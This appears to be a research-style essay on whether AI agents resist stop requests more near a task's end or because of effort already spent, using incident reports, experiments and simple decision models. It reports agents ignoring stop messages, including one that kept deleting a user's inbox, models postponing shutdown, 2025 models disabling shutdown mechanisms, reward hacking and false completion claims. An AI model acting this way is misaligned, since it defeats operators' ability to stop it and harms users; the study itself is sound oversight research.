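# Do AI agents resist stopping more when a task is nearly finished?

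## Stopping an agent in the middle of a task

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a command line, a web browser or an email account. The people who run agents sometimes want to stop one early, because the task was a mistake or because the agent has begun to do damage. They send it a message telling it to stop, and it usually does, but sometimes it keeps working. It seems plausible that this happens more often when the task is nearly finished. If so, the cause could be how little work remains or how much the agent has already done.

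In a widely reported case from February 2026, Summer Yue, the director of safety and alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, was using OpenClaw to manage an email inbox. Krebs on Security (2026) describes OpenClaw as an open-source agent that runs on the user's own computer and connects to chat apps such as WhatsApp. According to *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'* (Ahmed, 2026), a column for Fortune, Yue tried the agent on a small "toy" inbox before using it on the real one. Yue's instruction was to suggest what to archive or delete and to do nothing until told, but the agent started deleting anyway. Willison (2026) reproduces the messages that followed. At 6:00 in the evening Yue asked the agent what it was doing, and over the next three minutes told it not to do that, then to stop, then, in capitals, to stop again. The agent kept issuing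 commands, one of them with a note about looping until everything old was gone. Yue ran to the computer and killed the processes by hand, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director*.

The incident does not show why the agent went on, although its behavior looks like an effort to finish the job. Yue blamed compaction, in which the software shortens the record of a run that has grown too long for the model to read at once. Yue said the shortened version had lost the original instruction. That may explain why the deleting began, but not why it continued after several new messages. The model may simply never have received those messages. According to OpenClaw's *Command Queue* (2026), a design note from January, the software by default held messages that arrived during a run and delivered them together once the run had ended. It is unclear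 which setting Yue had. Commenters also pointed out that OpenClaw catches a plain "stop" without consulting the model. The release notes for version 2026.2.24 of OpenClaw (2026) add "stop openclaw" and "do not do that" to the phrases it catches, so two of Yue's messages were probably not on the list when Yue sent them.

Landymore's *Meta's Head of AI Safety Just Made a Mistake* quotes the agent as later writing that it remembered the instruction and had violated it. But Yue had just asked whether it remembered, and that question would have put the instruction back into the model's context. None of these accounts gives the number of emails remaining at 6:03, so we can't tell from them whether the incident happened early or late in the task.

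### How a stop request reaches an agent

An agent consists of a model, which reads and writes text, and a harness, the software around the model. The harness passes the model its instructions, runs the tools it calls and returns the results. Anthropic, for example, calls Claude Code the harness and Claude the model inside it.

The model and the harness run in a loop. The model reads the record so far and writes a tool call, such as a command to list the files in a folder. The harness runs the command and adds the output to the record, which the model reads before writing its next call. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* describes the cycle as gathering context, acting and checking the result, repeated until the task is complete. OpenAI's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* defines the end more exactly, as the point when the model produces a message for the user instead of another tool call.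 The full record of messages, actions and results is the agent's trajectory.

An agent keeps going as long as each output contains another tool call. To stop, the model has to write an output without one, even if its past twenty or two hundred outputs all contained one.

A stop request is a message telling a running agent to cease work, whether it is worded as a halt, a cancellation or a shutdown. It can arrive as an ordinary message from the user. OpenClaw's *Command queue* describes a newer default in which the harness delivers such a message after the current tool calls finish and before the model's next turn, so even prompt delivery lags by a step. The request can also arrive in a tool's output, as when a server appends a notice to the result of a command. Or the harness can insert what reads like an automatic system notice that a shutdown signal has been sent or that the agent has used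 95% of its token budget (its allowance of text to read and write). The model receives all of these as text in the same record. Anthropic's kit for building agents even uses the same message type for tool results and messages that a user sends mid-run.

Whether a model reacts to a halt at all depends heavily on where the message appears. In *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?*, Munirathinam (2026) gave agents a harmless job, checking a server's disk, memory, load and busiest processes and then writing a summary, and sent a halt after the first or second command. Two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, mentioned the halt in none of 20 runs when it was added to a command's output and in all 20 when the same text was placed in the conversation, but they never stopped in any of the 40 runs. Typically, they ran the remaining commands, wrote the summary and only then noted that someone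 had asked for a halt. Both models are now old, and Gemini 2.5 Flash, from the same period, stopped in 16 of 20 runs when the halt was in the command output.

An agent can "resist" a stop request only if the decision to stop is left to the model. Munirathinam also built an interceptor that scans every tool result for the halt notice and breaks the loop when it finds one. It stopped the agent in all 120 runs, because the model never got another turn. Without it, the models stopped in 28 of 120 runs on the same task. In practice, the decision is often left to the model, partly because a harness may break the loop at a bad moment.

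### Refusing, delaying, carrying on, making safe

Non-compliance here means any response to a stop request other than stopping. It includes several quite different behaviors, and not all studies count them the same way.

An agent asked to stop can refuse outright, agree to stop but ask to do something first, or silently carry on, with a next tool call that looks the same as it would have without the request. *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes these responses in a much larger set of tests than Munirathinam's. The researchers took recorded coding sessions, cut them off at some point, inserted a stop request and looked at what the model did next. The model could stop, postpone, refuse, or ask for a check of the request's digital signature to confirm that it came from the real operator. Across seven models, non-compliance ranged from 0.8% to 3.6% depending on the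 set of tasks, so a properly authenticated request usually works. In a smaller batch of runs without the signature system, non-compliance was mostly higher, and 385 of the 502 non-compliant responses (77%) were silent continuation, which a search for explicit refusals would miss.

Biyani and colleagues also counted some responses as non-compliant even though the model had agreed to stop. On one set of tasks, recordings of real developers at work, these made up 18.5% of the non-compliant responses that the researchers could label. The model answered with the action for postponing, although it had not asked for any delay. Counting these responses as non-compliance is defensible, but they are hardly resistance.

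A fourth response is to take one more step to reach a safe state before stopping, which looks like non-compliance but may be what the operator wants. If an agent is told to stop halfway through moving customer records from one database to another, stopping immediately could leave some records in both places and some in neither. Undoing the half-finished move first would leave the records in a safe state. Perez (2026), in *The Law of Stop*, notes that the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to have a stop button or similar procedure that lets them "come to a halt in a safe state", but complains that such rules rarely specify what a safe state is. Munirathinam's proposed standard for halts likewise allows the minimal step needed to reach a safe state, and forbids treating an unfinished task as a reason to continue. The experiment, however, counted an agent as stopped only if it ran no further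 commands. That rule works for a read-only health check, where there is nothing to make safe, but in the database example it would have marked a careful agent as disobedient.

Near the end of a task, it is harder to distinguish delaying a shutdown from making the work safe to leave, because the tidiest way to leave the work may be to finish it. In one of Biyani and colleagues' tests, the model Kimi K3 checked a shutdown request, confirmed that it was genuine, and then asked to postpone because its fix was "complete and unsubmitted". It is more natural to call this delay, since an unsubmitted fix harms nobody and the operator had asked the agent to stop. But it could also be called making safe, so a scorer has to decide, and such cases will be more common near the end of tasks.

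### Work done and work left

Work done is the effort the agent has already spent on the task when the stop request arrives, and work left is the effort it would still need to finish.

A near-completion effect is a rise in non-compliance caused by having little work left, with the amount of work done held constant. Suppose two agents have each taken 20 steps and differ only in that one has 2 steps left and the other has 60. The effect is present if the agent with 2 steps left is more likely to ignore a stop request. A sunk-cost effect is a rise in non-compliance caused by having done a lot of work, with the amount of work left held constant. It would be present if, of two agents with 10 steps left, one that had taken 200 steps was harder to stop than one that had taken 5.

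Both comparisons need tasks of different lengths. Within a single task they are impossible, because every step that adds to the work done takes the same amount off the work left. Here is a task of 40 equal steps:

| Request arrives after | Work done | Work left | Resistance if nearness is the cause | Resistance if spent effort is the cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step 10 | 10 | 30 | Low | Low |
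| Step 20 | 20 | 20 | Middling | Middling |
| Step 38 | 38 | 2 | High | High |

If every task in an experiment has the same length, the results can't show whether an agent resists stopping because it is nearly finished or because it has already done so much work. Suppose an agent stops when asked at step 10 of a 40-step task but carries on when asked at step 38. By then it has only 2 steps left, but it has also completed 38, and either could explain the result. Repeating the test on a thousand 40-step tasks would make the finding more certain but wouldn't separate the two explanations, because steps completed and steps remaining always add up to 40 (in a regression, the two variables would be perfectly collinear).

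In real tasks, steps are not equal, and an agent has no counter showing that it is on step 38 of 40. Nearness to the end can influence a model only through hints in the record, such as a test suite that now passes or a to-do list with one item unticked. Unlike an experimenter who has the whole recording, the model at step 38 does not know how the run will end. Studies tend to measure the injection position, meaning how far through a recorded trajectory the request is inserted, from 0 at the start to 1 at the end. Biyani and colleagues warn that this measures neither elapsed time nor work completed. An agent may fix a bug in the first third of a session and spend the rest checking the fix. *When Users Change Their Mind* (2026), a study of web-browsing agents whose users add to, revise or retract part of a request mid-task, also uses a share of the record, by default interrupting the agent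 at 60% of the length of an uninterrupted run.

The record also grows as the agent works, so late in a long task the operator's instructions are further back. Compaction may have made them less clear or dropped them, as Yue believed had happened to the instruction about the inbox. An agent could therefore become harder to stop towards the end even if neither effect is present.

### Why the cause matters

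The cause of resistance matters even to an operator who only wants the agent to stop, because sunk cost and nearness to completion predict resistance at different moments. Suppose one agent is 200 steps into a 400-step job and another is 8 steps into a 10-step errand. If resistance comes from sunk cost, the long job should be harder to stop, even though it is only half done. If it comes from nearness, the errand should be harder to stop, and the long job should be fairly easy to halt for now.

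The harm from ignoring a stop request also depends on how much of the task is left. An agent that ignores a request with 2 steps left will take 2 more steps, which is tolerable unless the last one sends the payment or publishes the code. An agent that ignores a request at step 200 of 400 may do damage for another 200 steps.

The right precaution depends on why agents resist stopping. If they resist because the task is nearly finished, the obvious precaution is to take the last step away from the model, so that the harness submits or sends the result only after a person approves. That would do little if they resist because of the work they have already done, since they could then resist halfway through the task. It would make more sense to keep runs short, or to hand the work at intervals to a fresh agent that gets the current files without the long history of producing them. If agents carry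 on because they have misread the request to stop or doubt where it came from, none of these precautions would help, and the operator should fix the wording of the request and the channel used to send it.

There are three views of why agents carry on when told to stop. One is that being close to finishing makes an agent harder to stop, because so little work remains. Another is that the effort already spent makes it harder to stop, much as people stick with a failing project because of what they have put into it. The third is that agents carry on because their instructions conflict or the request to stop looks doubtful, rather than because of either effect. Supporters of this view also use it to explain the shutdown experiments of 2025, in which some models disabled the mechanism meant to switch them off.

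## The case that nearness to the finish makes agents resist stopping

In 1932, the American psychologist Clark Hull proposed that motivation to reach a goal increases as the goal gets closer, an idea he called the goal gradient. He tested it by timing rats over each six-foot stretch of a straight runway, and reported in 1934 that they ran faster as they got closer to the food. *The Goal-Gradient Hypothesis Resurrected* (Kivetz, Urminsky and Zheng, 2006) also describes a 1948 experiment by Brown that more closely resembles telling an agent to stop. Brown attached rats to a device that halted them on the way to food and measured how hard they pulled. They pulled harder when they were stopped near the food.

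Researchers took longer to find the same effect in people. *Impatient to Receive or Impatient to Achieve* (Jang, Urminsky and Goswami, 2023) reports that early attempts to copy the animal experiments failed; for example, people did not walk faster as they neared food or money.

### Coffee cards and song ratings

Kivetz and colleagues found clearer evidence at a university café, where customers who bought ten coffees got one free. They worked out when each purchase took place from serial numbers on the card stamps. On 949 completed cards, the average gap between purchases shrank by 0.7 days, or 20%, from the first gap to the last. Customers who went on to a second card slowed down again, which a growing coffee habit would not explain. The last two gaps on their first card averaged 2.2 and 2.1 days, and the first two on their second card averaged 3.1 and 2.7 days.

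All of these cards came from people who finished. The researchers also bought back 73 cards from customers who were still collecting stamps, and found that these customers had not steadily sped up. Another 42 customers carried cards that could not earn a free coffee, and received $20 for taking part however much they bought. These customers slowed down as their cards filled. A nearly full card seems to encourage people to buy sooner only when they gain something by filling it.

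As with agent tasks that all have the same length, customers could be speeding up because of the stamps they had earned or the stamps they still needed. To help separate these explanations, the researchers gave 108 customers either an empty 10-stamp card or a 12-stamp card with two stamps already on it, described as a bonus for joining. Both groups had to buy ten coffees, but customers with the empty card took 15.6 days on average, while those with the bonus stamps took 12.7. They had done nothing to earn those two stamps, so sunk cost is an unlikely explanation for the difference. As a check, the researchers asked 118 train travelers to imagine losing a similar card for pizzas. People were more upset if they had imagined paying for the pizzas that earned the two stamps (2.1 on a seven-point scale) than if the stamps were free (1.7), and losing a card with free stamps upset them no more than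 losing an empty one.

The result counts against a simple version of the near-completion view, because both groups had the same amount of real work left. Kivetz and colleagues conclude that motivation depends on the share of the original distance still to go, which was 100% for the empty card and 83% for the other. If agents worked the same way, one with 2 steps left out of 100 would be harder to stop than one with 2 left out of 10. An experimenter who kept the work left at 2 steps and varied the total would then see resistance rise with work done, and could easily mistake this for a sunk-cost effect.

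Speeding up is also different from refusing to stop, and data from a music website are closer evidence of the second. The site gave people a $25 gift certificate for rating 51 songs, which took about four minutes each. People left the site 41 times after rating one song, but only once with one song to go, although at least 262 of the 371 attempts reached that point. *Pardon the Interruption* (Jhang and Lynch, 2015) found that people close to finishing a task were less willing to accept an otherwise attractive interruption. This is probably the closest human parallel to a stop request, though people are free to decline an interruption and an agent is supposed to obey its operator.

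Language models might have picked up the same tendency from human writing, but that is conjecture. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (2026) compared people with several models from 2025 on a task in which they could drop their current goal for a better one. Claude Sonnet 4.5 switched goals in only 10 of 40 runs, and only once in each of those. On a measure of persistence, GPT-5 scored 4.55, people scored 3.17, and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 2.49. Some models do persist with their goals, but these scores don't show whether they did so because the goal was near or because of the effort they had already made.

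### A calculation that ignores the past

An agent that rationally considers only the future consequences of its choices can become harder to stop near the end of a task, so the case for a near-completion effect does not depend on agents resembling people.

Suppose an agent has r steps left and each step succeeds with probability q, so that it finishes with probability qʳ. Let R be the reward for finishing, c the cost of each step and S the value the agent places on obeying a stop request. These numbers describe how the agent chooses and imply nothing about feelings. The agent continues if

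qʳ·R − c·r > S

Take R = 10, q = 0.95, c = 0.1 and S = 5, which are invented values.

| Steps left | Chance of finishing | Value of continuing | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 13% | −2.7 | Stops |
| 20 | 36% | 1.6 | Stops |
| 9 | 63% | 5.4 | Continues |
| 2 | 90% | 8.8 | Continues |

With ten steps left, the value of continuing is just under 5, so the agent switches from obeying to resisting when it has nine left. Its values have not changed, including the 5 it places on obedience, but finishing is now likely enough, and requires few enough further steps, to outweigh obeying. The formula does not include work already done, so an agent 31 steps into a 40-step task makes the same choice as an agent 1 step into a 10-step task.

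The argument only applies to agents that put a limited value on obeying. If S were above 10, this agent would stop whenever asked. Models nearly always obeyed properly authenticated requests in tests by Biyani and colleagues, so S must usually be high. A supporter of the view has to claim that S is sometimes too low to make an agent stop, mostly near the end of a task.

The formula simplifies a good deal. It counts all the remaining steps against the agent, even if the agent fails early and never takes them. Counting only the steps the agent can expect to take raises the value at 20 steps left from 1.6 to 2.3, still well below 5. The formula also keeps S constant, although obeying should matter more if the last step sends a payment. The most doubtful assumption is probably that the agent knows how many steps are left, since a real agent can only guess.

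Some evidence supports a constant q. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, argued that agents run a roughly constant risk of failure for each minute the work would take a human, so their success rate falls exponentially with the length of the task. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) fitted curves to 36 combinations of model and task, and the curve that a constant q produces fitted best in 28. Ord has since concluded that the risk probably declines as a task goes on. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) objects that comparing tasks of different lengths can't show this. If some tasks are riskier per step than others, the combined curve will look like a declining risk even when the risk within each task is constant.

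The dispute matters here because, if the risk of failure declines with each step, an agent that has completed many steps would have better odds on its next one, and so more reason to continue. This would not be a sunk-cost effect in the usual sense, since the past steps would count only as evidence about the steps to come.

If q is raised to 0.99 and the other numbers stay the same, the agent starts resisting when 26 steps remain rather than nine. More reliable agents should therefore start resisting earlier in a task, unless they also value obeying more.

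Discounting, which means valuing a reward less the longer it takes to arrive, widens the gap between the value of continuing early in a task and near its end. If each step of delay reduces the reward's value by 5%, the value of continuing drops from 1.6 to −0.7 with 20 steps left, but only from 8.8 to 7.9 with two. In people, discounting and the goal gradient are easy to confuse because finishing a task and receiving the reward usually happen together. When Jang and colleagues varied the two separately, both affected people's choices. Some of what looks like a goal gradient may therefore be discounting.

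### What training rewards

Developers train agents partly by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks many times and training makes the behavior in its better attempts more likely. According to the survey *Beyond Pipelines* (2025), rewarding only a correct final answer has become one of the mainstream methods for mathematics and coding. With this method, an attempt that stops two steps before the end gets no reward, just like one that stops at the beginning.

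However, an agent gives up more expected reward by stopping near the end. With the numbers above, it gives up a 36% chance of the reward if it stops with 20 steps left and a 90% chance if it stops with two left. If a model learns to act on that difference, it will learn to persist most strongly when it is nearly done, even though no one intended this. This is conjecture. Training tasks may contain no stop requests, in which case a habit of finishing learned in training would have to carry over to them.

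Li and Shi (2026), in *RLVP*, provide the most relevant evidence that rewarding only results can teach a model to ignore other instructions. They trained small models on simulated system-administration and customer-service tasks with rules that made no difference to success, such as not repeating a request that someone had just refused. Models rewarded only for the outcome learned to solve the tasks but broke the rules in nearly every attempt. When the researchers added a penalty for each violation, the violations almost disappeared and success stayed high. The models could have followed these rules without losing any reward, but an agent that obeys a stop request loses all of it, so one would expect outcome-only training to make agents disobey stop requests even more. However, Li and Shi did not test stop requests, and a rule about how to do a task differs from an instruction to abandon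 it.

Some training recipes reward completion more directly, although their details do not always support the view that agents resist stopping more near the finish. *Long-MDR* (2026), a recipe for research agents, gives a bonus for completion and penalizes unsuccessful attempts that stop after very few tool calls. The penalty discourages quitting early and would not affect an agent that stopped late. *RUBAS* (2026), a recipe for making agents safer, gives a fixed score of −0.5 to attempts in which the model runs out of its token allowance before ending its output, which it calls "incomplete". An agent that stopped when asked would not receive that score.

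Discounting is rare in this kind of training. In the method Li and Shi describe, each attempt gets a single score for its outcome, and a slow success scores the same as a quick one. Delay can lower the score only if the designers penalize length or set a limit that long attempts may hit.

There is better evidence that training can make a model pursue success too hard in general. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that a model deliberately trained on tasks that allowed cheating became willing to take harmful actions to succeed at a task. The fuller account, *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, found no sign that this model tried to preserve itself or sought reward beyond the task at hand. This fits the near-completion view, which requires only that an agent wants to finish its current task. *Reward hacking without egregious misalignment* found that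 a model trained to cheat did little else wrong beyond seeking success or reward where it could get them fairly easily. A nearly finished task is about as easy a success as an agent can get, but the experiment did not vary how much work was left.

Training does not fully explain even this general drive. Anthropic's *Alignment assessment cybersecurity incidents* reports that the company's models tended to keep trying to solve a task even when this could do harm, though in some cases they tried to stop. It found no single root cause in training for the biased reasoning involved. None of this work shows that the drive to finish gets stronger as the finish approaches, so that claim still rests on the calculation.

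### Agents that quit too soon

One objection is that agents often stop before finishing a task, even when nobody has asked them to. This is hard to explain if nearness to the finish makes them strongly resist stopping.

*BABA-Bench* (Vasudevan, Mehta and Sweeney, 2026) tested 14 models on 47 simulated cases in which an agent helps a patient get care, for instance by finding out which insurance plan covers a walker and ordering one. Of 1,974 runs, 1,053 did not reach all the required outcomes. In 744 of these (71%), the agent declared the case finished while required work was still open. Only 219 reached the 150-action limit. The agents had usually made a real start, since just 3% of the early finishes came before any action that changed the simulated case.

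One explanation is that the agents thought they had finished. The software showed them how many actions they had left but not which outcomes they had to reach, so they had to judge for themselves how much work remained, and they were often wrong. Agents clearly claimed completion in their closing summaries in 717 runs, and 233 of those claims (32%) were false. An agent that wrongly believes no work remains will stop even if it is strongly drawn to finishing.

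Misjudgment cannot explain all of the early finishes, though. Even if all 233 false claims came from early finishes, that leaves around 500 in which the agent did not clearly claim to be done. Many of those agents may have given up even though they knew work was left.

The formula is also consistent with giving up. In the table above, continuing has a negative value with 40 steps left, so the agent would quit without being asked to stop. An agent that cannot see a way to finish is in a similar position. When Vasudevan and colleagues gave two models a route checked in advance, the share of runs that reached every outcome without breaking a rule rose from 29.8% to 91.5% for Gemini 3.7 Flash and from 44.0% to 97.2% for Muse Spark 1.2. Before it had the route, Gemini had quit all its failed runs with actions left, but it nearly always finished once it knew the way.

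Older models seem to have been only weakly goal-directed in general. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, asked models to measure simulated blocks and build towers from them. Most did not make full use of their abilities, and they took fewer measurements when measuring was part of a larger job than when it was the whole job. The study is weak evidence about current agents because its newest models date from early 2025.

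Early quitting shows that agents are not determined to finish every task no matter what. But their tendency to keep going could still be weak when the end is far off or they can't see it, and strong when it is near. Researchers could test this by counting how many required outcomes each agent had left when it quit. If nearness to the finish makes agents resist stopping, they should seldom quit when they can see that only one outcome is left.

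### What should happen if the view is right

If this view is right, an agent's resistance should depend on how much work it believes is left, not on how much it has done. Suppose an agent at step 38 of 40 learns that the job needs 30 more steps than planned. Its completed work hasn't changed, but with 32 steps left, the value of continuing falls from 8.8 to −1.3, and the agent should become easy to stop. An agent saying that it is nearly finished would also fit this view, but that is much weaker evidence than such a change in behavior.

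Resistance should also fall if finishing loses its value, just as the café customers did not speed up when a full card earned them nothing. If the agent learns that the operator will delete the result, R might drop from 10 to 4. Continuing with two steps left is then worth 3.4 to the agent, less than the 5 it places on obeying, so it stops.

People tend to cancel tasks whose results they no longer want, so a stop request is often evidence that the result is no longer wanted. An agent that understood this would place less value on finishing once it received the request, and would rarely resist, even at the last step. The view that nearness to the finish makes agents resist therefore depends on agents continuing to value completion after the operator has stopped caring about it. Training that rewards finished tasks might well produce such agents, since the reward does not depend on whether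 anyone still wants the result.

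## The case that effort already spent makes agents resist stopping

The sunk-cost effect is best known from studies of people, who often carry on with something because of what they have already put into it, even though they can't get that back. In a classic experiment from *The Psychology of Sunk Cost*, Arkes and Blumer (1985) asked 61 students to imagine having bought a $100 ticket for a ski trip to Michigan and a $50 ticket for a trip to Wisconsin that they expected to enjoy more. The trips fell on the same weekend, and it was too late to sell or return either ticket. Wisconsin was the better choice because the money was gone either way, but 33 students chose Michigan.

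Arkes and Blumer also ran an experiment with real money. A university theater sold season tickets at the normal price of $15 or at a discount of $2 or $7, assigned at random. Over the first five plays, people who had paid full price used an average of 4.11 tickets, compared with 3.32 and 3.29 in the discount groups. Over the last five plays, the groups did not differ significantly. This is fairly weak evidence because each group had fewer than 20 people, but it suggests that a sunk cost may lose its influence over time.

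Their most striking result is harder to interpret. Students imagined running an airline company that had spent $10 million developing a plane invisible to radar. The project was 90% complete when a rival began selling a better plane. Of 48 students, 41 said they would spend the last 10% of the budget. When the company had spent nothing and students were asked whether to put $1 million into such a plane, 10 of 60 said yes. The amount left to spend was about the same in both versions, but the share left was 10% in one and 100% in the other. Café customers with loyalty cards seemed to respond to the share left, so the students may have done so too.

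Past spending also made people more optimistic. Students who read that the company had already invested put the plane's chance of financial success at 41%, compared with 34% for the others. Arkes and Blumer could not tell whether this optimism led people to continue or they became optimistic to justify continuing.

### Waste and responsibility

Arkes and Blumer thought people keep investing because stopping would mean admitting they had wasted the earlier money. In 1976, the organizational psychologist Barry Staw had offered a related explanation, that people persist to justify a decision they feel responsible for. In his experiment, business students chose which of two company divisions should receive research money, learned how that division had performed, and then divided a further sum between the two. Students gave the most to the original division when they had chosen it themselves and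 it had done badly.

Attempts to replicate Staw's study, *Knee-deep in the big muddy*, have had mixed results. FORRT, an organization that promotes reproducible research, lists one failed and one mixed replication. A preregistered 2025 study, *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment*, found partial support. However, *Vicarious Entrapment*, a paper on the same behavior, cites three studies, including Staw's, in which people persisted less when they were not responsible for the original decision.

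According to the BehavioralEconomics.com entry *Sunk cost fallacy*, Sweis and colleagues found in 2018 that mice and rats, like people, are sensitive to sunk costs once they have decided to pursue a reward. This suggests that the effect may not require self-image or anything like embarrassment about waste, which makes it more plausible in AI agents.

### Putting a price on quitting

Kleinberg, Oren and colleagues (2021) model the effect mathematically in *Stochastic Model for Sunk Cost Bias*. Their agent incurs a cost for each step towards a goal and can quit at any point. An unbiased agent quits when the expected payoff from continuing falls below zero. An agent with sunk-cost bias treats quitting as a loss of λ times its total cost so far, so it continues as long as the expected payoff is better than that loss. A higher λ means a stronger bias, and a λ of 0 means none.

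Their example is a slot machine that pays $10 with probability 1/3. The first round costs $3 and the second costs $4. The expected win is $3.33, so the first round is worth playing, but the second loses 67 cents on average. To a gambler with λ = 1/3 who has lost the first round, quitting seems to cost a third of the $3 already spent, or $1. That is more than the average loss from playing again, so the gambler plays.

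The same term can be added to the earlier formula for when an agent ignores a stop request. If the agent has taken d steps at a cost of c each, it continues if

qʳ·R − c·r + λ·c·d > S

As before, r is the number of steps left, q is the chance that each step succeeds, R is the reward for finishing, and S is the value the agent places on obeying. The table uses the same invented numbers (R = 10, q = 0.95, c = 0.1 and S = 5), with λ = 1.

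| Steps done | Steps left | Value of continuing, ignoring the past | Value with sunk cost | What the biased agent does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20 | 1.6 | 2.6 | Stops |
| 50 | 20 | 1.6 | 6.6 | Continues |
| 100 | 40 | −2.7 | 7.3 | Continues |

With 20 steps left, this agent starts to resist once it has done 35 steps, or 69 if λ is 0.5. The last row shows how sunk cost could cause more trouble than nearness to the finish. An agent that ignored past effort would give up there without being asked, but the biased agent refuses to stop and has 40 steps in which to do damage.

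Within a single task, though, the bias is hard to see, because agents with and without it both obey early and resist late. In a 40-step task, an agent that ignores the past starts resisting with 9 steps left, and one with λ = 1 starts with 16 left.

Kleinberg and colleagues distinguish agents that foresee their own bias from agents that don't. A gambler who foresees it knows that after losing the first round, they will play the second. The two rounds together lose about 11 cents on average, so this gambler never starts. A gambler who doesn't foresee it always expects to quit after one more round, and in some tasks the resulting losses grow exponentially with the number of stages. When asked to stop, an agent like this could promise to stop after the next step, then make the same promise after that step.

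It is sometimes reasonable to take past effort into account. Kleinberg and colleagues note that when the length of a project is unknown, the time already spent can help predict when it will end. An agent that has ruled out nine of ten possible causes of a bug has good reason to think it is close to a fix. If it then resists stopping, it does so because little work seems to be left.

### How a model could acquire the bias

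Human writing includes many examples of people who keep putting money into failing projects because of what they have already spent, but also many explanations of why this is a mistake. It is hard to predict which would influence a model more.

The record of past work may also directly influence what a model writes next. When an agent's tool call fails, the harness normally adds the call and its error message to the record so that the model can avoid the mistake. *Feedback That Backfires* (Gumaan, 2026) measured how likely six small models were to write the same call before and after this addition. When the models chose among four possible calls, the probability of choosing the failed one rose from 0.06 to 0.54.

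To find out why, Gumaan replaced the error message with a neutral acknowledgement that didn't say whether the call had worked. Most of the increase remained, and the call's text alone accounted for 83% of the increase, so the models were mainly copying that text. Telling them not to repeat the call did not make them less likely to do so, but replacing its exact text with a description of the failure removed 76% of the increase.

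If a long run of tool calls similarly makes another tool call more likely, agents would become harder to stop as they did more work. This would count as a sunk-cost effect even if the agent placed no value on its past effort. It is probably the strongest form of the view, because it relies on a known tendency of language models rather than a resemblance to people. But Gumaan's models had at most 1.7 billion parameters, far fewer than the models that usually run agents, and repeating a particular failed call is different from continuing a task.

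### Investment decisions

The simplest way to test a model for sunk-cost bias is to give it the kind of question Arkes and Blumer gave students. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (Bose, 2026) did this with gpt-oss-120B, an OpenAI model that anyone can download. The model read about a struggling project, with or without a sentence about earlier investment, and decided whether to continue it. Across 12 versions of the test, the sentence made no difference in nine and changed the rate of continuing by less than 2 percentage points in the other three. Bose puts the effect in people at about 35 points.

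In some versions, Bose told the model which psychological effect the experiment was about, and it still showed no bias. Yet the model could imitate human subjects. When Bose named a famous conformity experiment, the model went along with a group's obviously wrong answer in 83% of trials, but it never did so when the experiment was unnamed. Bose also cites a study by Pagliaro that found weak or negligible sunk-cost effects in eight models.

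These results count against a strong, general bias, but the tests could have missed a moderate one. Bose's scenarios explicitly described the project as having poor prospects and abandoning it as more cost-effective. When the case for quitting is that clear, a biased model and an unbiased one may both quit every time. In the first row of the table above, sunk cost raises the value of continuing from 1.6 to 2.6, but the agent stops either way. An experimenter who tested only that case would conclude that the agent had no bias, even though its λ is 1. A better test would use decisions in which the model values continuing and stopping about equally.

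Barkett, Long and Kröger (2025), in *Getting out of the Big-Muddy*, repeated Staw's experiment with o4-mini, an OpenAI model from that year. The model put $10 million into one of two divisions, saw the results and then divided another $20 million. It gave a failing division an average of $4.65 million when it had chosen that division itself, and $5.18 million when a predecessor had chosen it. Staw's explanation predicts the opposite, that the model would give more to a division it had chosen itself.

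The model did persist with failing investments under two other conditions. In one experiment, pairs of agents discussed the decision over three rounds of messages. They favored the failing division in 99.2% of trials when they decided as equals, and in 46.2% when one was an executive with the final say and the other an adviser. But every pair started with a failed investment, so there was no comparison with pairs that had invested nothing. The agents may simply have reinforced each other's opinions. The paper also reports an impossible set of averages for the share allocated to one division, with 46.2% and 99.2% for two groups of almost equal size but 48.7% overall.

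In the other experiment, the model played a finance executive who had championed a declining division for more than 20 years. The executive was going through a divorce, had a child's college tuition to pay, was worried about losing the job and held stock options tied to the division. The model gave the division an average of 68.95% of a $50 million budget. Barkett and colleagues did not run a version without these pressures, so we can't tell how much the long commitment contributed. The stock options alone gave the executive a reason to favor the division for future personal gain, regardless of past investment.

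### Ten steps down a dead end

Xiao and Yu (2026), in *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, used tasks closer to real agent work. They built small collections of documents about fictional people and events and had agents search them to answer questions. For example, agents had to find which organization the curator of the "Norwick Trials" had founded. Four documents led to the answer, but another chain of documents, starting from the event's organizing committee, did not.

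Xiao and Yu started the agent with a prefilled history, a record of earlier steps that they had written themselves and presented as the agent's own. It contained ten searches along the dead end, each with its results. The agent could then make 12 tool calls. Xiao and Yu counted it as having switched strategy if at least one of its own searches returned mostly documents from the useful route.

Any long history might make an agent search badly, so the researchers also gave the same agents a neutral history of ten searches for unrelated documents in the same collection. It had the same structure as the dead-end history and was within 5% of its length. The table shows how much less often agents switched after the dead-end history than after the neutral one. The last column comes from a separate comparison, in which the researchers described the earlier work as either the agent's own or another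 assistant's.

| Model | Drop in switching after a dead end (points) | Change in switching if the work was another's (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Next | 63.5 | −8.0 |
| GLM-5 | 17.4 | −3.0 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 15.0 | 0.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 8.0 | 0.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 7.5 | −0.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 6.7 | −1.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 5.0 | 0.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 3.6 | +2.0 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 0.0 | −0.5 |
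| Claude Fable 5 | Not run | +1.0 |

Eight of the nine models switched significantly less often after the dead end. The effect was largest for Qwen3-Next, which switched every time when it had no history, 87% of the time after the neutral history and 23.5% of the time after the dead end. The other models still switched in more than 80% of cases. Claude Fable 5 could not be tested this way because its safety filters block invented tool histories.

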